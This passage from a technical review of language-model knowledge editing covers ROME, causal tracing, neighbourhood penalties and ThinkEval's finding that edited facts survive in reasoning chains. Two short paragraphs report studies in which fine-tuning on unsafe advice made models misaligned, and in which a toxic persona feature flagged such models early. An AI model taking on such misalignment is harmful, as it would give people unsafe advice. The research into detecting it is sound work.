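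This would help explain why edits so rarely change the answer to the question about the lead actor in *Titanic*. By the time the model has identified the actor as DiCaprio, its computation may already be past the layer that ROME edited. The missing edge would then result from the location of the edit, and the model might still use DiCaprio's citizenship to work out the currency.

### Where models store facts and where editing works

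ROME's design relies on causal tracing, which suggests that models retrieve facts in their middle feed-forward layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether an edit works best in the layer where causal tracing locates the fact. They traced individual facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at various layers.

The researchers found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and how well editing worked there. Some layers were generally better to edit than others, but knowing where tracing had located a particular fact added almost nothing to predictions of an edit's success. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped only with edits that make the model give the right answer even when noise obscures the subject's name. That task closely resembles tracing, yet the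 tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

The structure of a transformer makes this less surprising. Every layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so an edit can insert a new answer in one layer and override an old answer that comes from another. A successful edit at layer 5 therefore shows that layer 5 can influence the answer, but not that the model stored the original fact there.

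If a ROME edit to one fact changes another, questions about the two facts probably produce similar keys in the edited layer. The model may still store the two original answers in different places, with the edit inserting its new value ahead of both. Side effects are therefore better evidence that two facts use the edited weights than that the model stores them together. Editing the same fact at several layers would show which inferred dependencies change with the choice of layer.

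Later studies found similar mismatches for learned behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers of a model at a time. Unsafe behaviour spread more readily to other areas when they trained early layers than when they trained late ones. From medical to DIY advice, the average slope was 0.63 for early layers and 0.37 for late ones. But adding an "unsafe" direction to the hidden states influenced the behaviour most effectively in the middle layers, rather than in the early layers, where training spread it most.

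Nadaf found that removing the persona directions from the hidden states during training prevented misalignment, but stopping the weights from changing along the same directions barely reduced it (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction). The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, finding a direction that controls a behaviour doesn't show which weights to edit to remove that behaviour.

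### Practical uses

These graphs can be useful even if their edges show only overlap and reveal nothing about inference. A developer deciding which facts to protect during an edit needs to know which answers are likely to change, but not whether they would change because of reasoning, shared weights or similar names.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Joint Neighborhood Optimization, the editing method in *Revisiting Ripple Effects*. For each fact that it changes, the method calculates an exposure score d, the highest cosine similarity between that fact's key and the keys of nearby facts it should preserve. It then discourages large changes with a penalty proportional to

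(1 + d) × (size of the change)²

Removing this penalty on Llama 3 lowered scores on two measures of preserving other facts by 16.3 and 19.2 points. However, that test removed the whole penalty, including the part that limits every change regardless of exposure, so the penalty might help mostly by making edits smaller. Setting d to the same value for every fact would show how much the information about overlap contributes.

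Baser and colleagues propose using CLaRE to protect the other facts in a cluster, but they haven't built this into an editing method. They also suggest testing edits to highly connected facts first when there isn't time to test every edit, but they haven't measured whether this finds more damage than testing edits at random. A simple trial would compare the damage from editing 100 highly connected facts with that from editing 100 random ones.

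Some evidence from a related case suggests that internal measurements can guide testing. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data. The model still scored zero on their misalignment test at 5%, but its score rose with more bad data. Developers could use such a feature to decide which models to test more closely, even without knowing which answers will change.

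Researchers can also check whether a model can still reconstruct a fact that an edit was supposed to remove. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edited model named Ilvermorny when asked directly, but it could still connect Harry to Gryffindor and Gryffindor to Hogwarts. Of 100 such chains of up to five steps, 80 still led to the old answer.

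ThinkEval builds the chains by prompting a model to reason step by step, extracting facts from its reasoning and linking them into a graph. People then remove errors and add facts that the model left out. The nodes are people, places and other things, and the edges are relations such as "belongs to", so an edge is not evidence that one belief depends on another.

The researchers score how well the old fact survives by asking about each link separately. For a chain i with nᵢ steps, let Rᵢ be the product of the probabilities of the original answers before the edit, and R′ᵢ the same product afterwards. Then

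recovery = Σ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / √nᵢ

The weights give short chains more influence. For the Harry Potter edit, the published score is 0.78, but the published scores for each chain length imply about 0.63. Both figures support the conclusion that much of the old fact survives.

ThinkEval's full test has 1,406 chains and covers five editing methods on three models. The table gives the results for Llama 3. Preservation measures how well the model keeps its answers about other subjects in the graph.

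| Method | Recovery of the old fact (lower is better) | Preservation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME seems best at removing the old fact, but it also does the most damage. The recovery score multiplies probabilities along a chain, so any damage to the links lowers it. If each link kept 68.5% of its original probability, a five-step chain would keep only about 15%, even if the edit did not target the old fact. A low recovery score is therefore good evidence of a thorough edit only if preservation is high, and none of the five methods achieved both.

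In tests, ThinkEval found leaks that direct questions miss, which makes it useful for diagnosis. Its developers haven't tested whether editing the surviving links would close those leaks without causing more damage. Someone would also have to decide which links should change. For example, if Harry attended Ilvermorny, he wouldn't be in Gryffindor, but Gryffindor would still belong to Hogwarts.

A graph of storage overlap can't find these chains by itself, because it doesn't show which facts follow from which. It could still help predict which chains will survive an edit. An edit is likely to disturb links that overlap strongly with the edited fact and leave the others intact. The links most likely to reveal the old answer are therefore those that are close to the edited fact in meaning but overlap little with it in storage.
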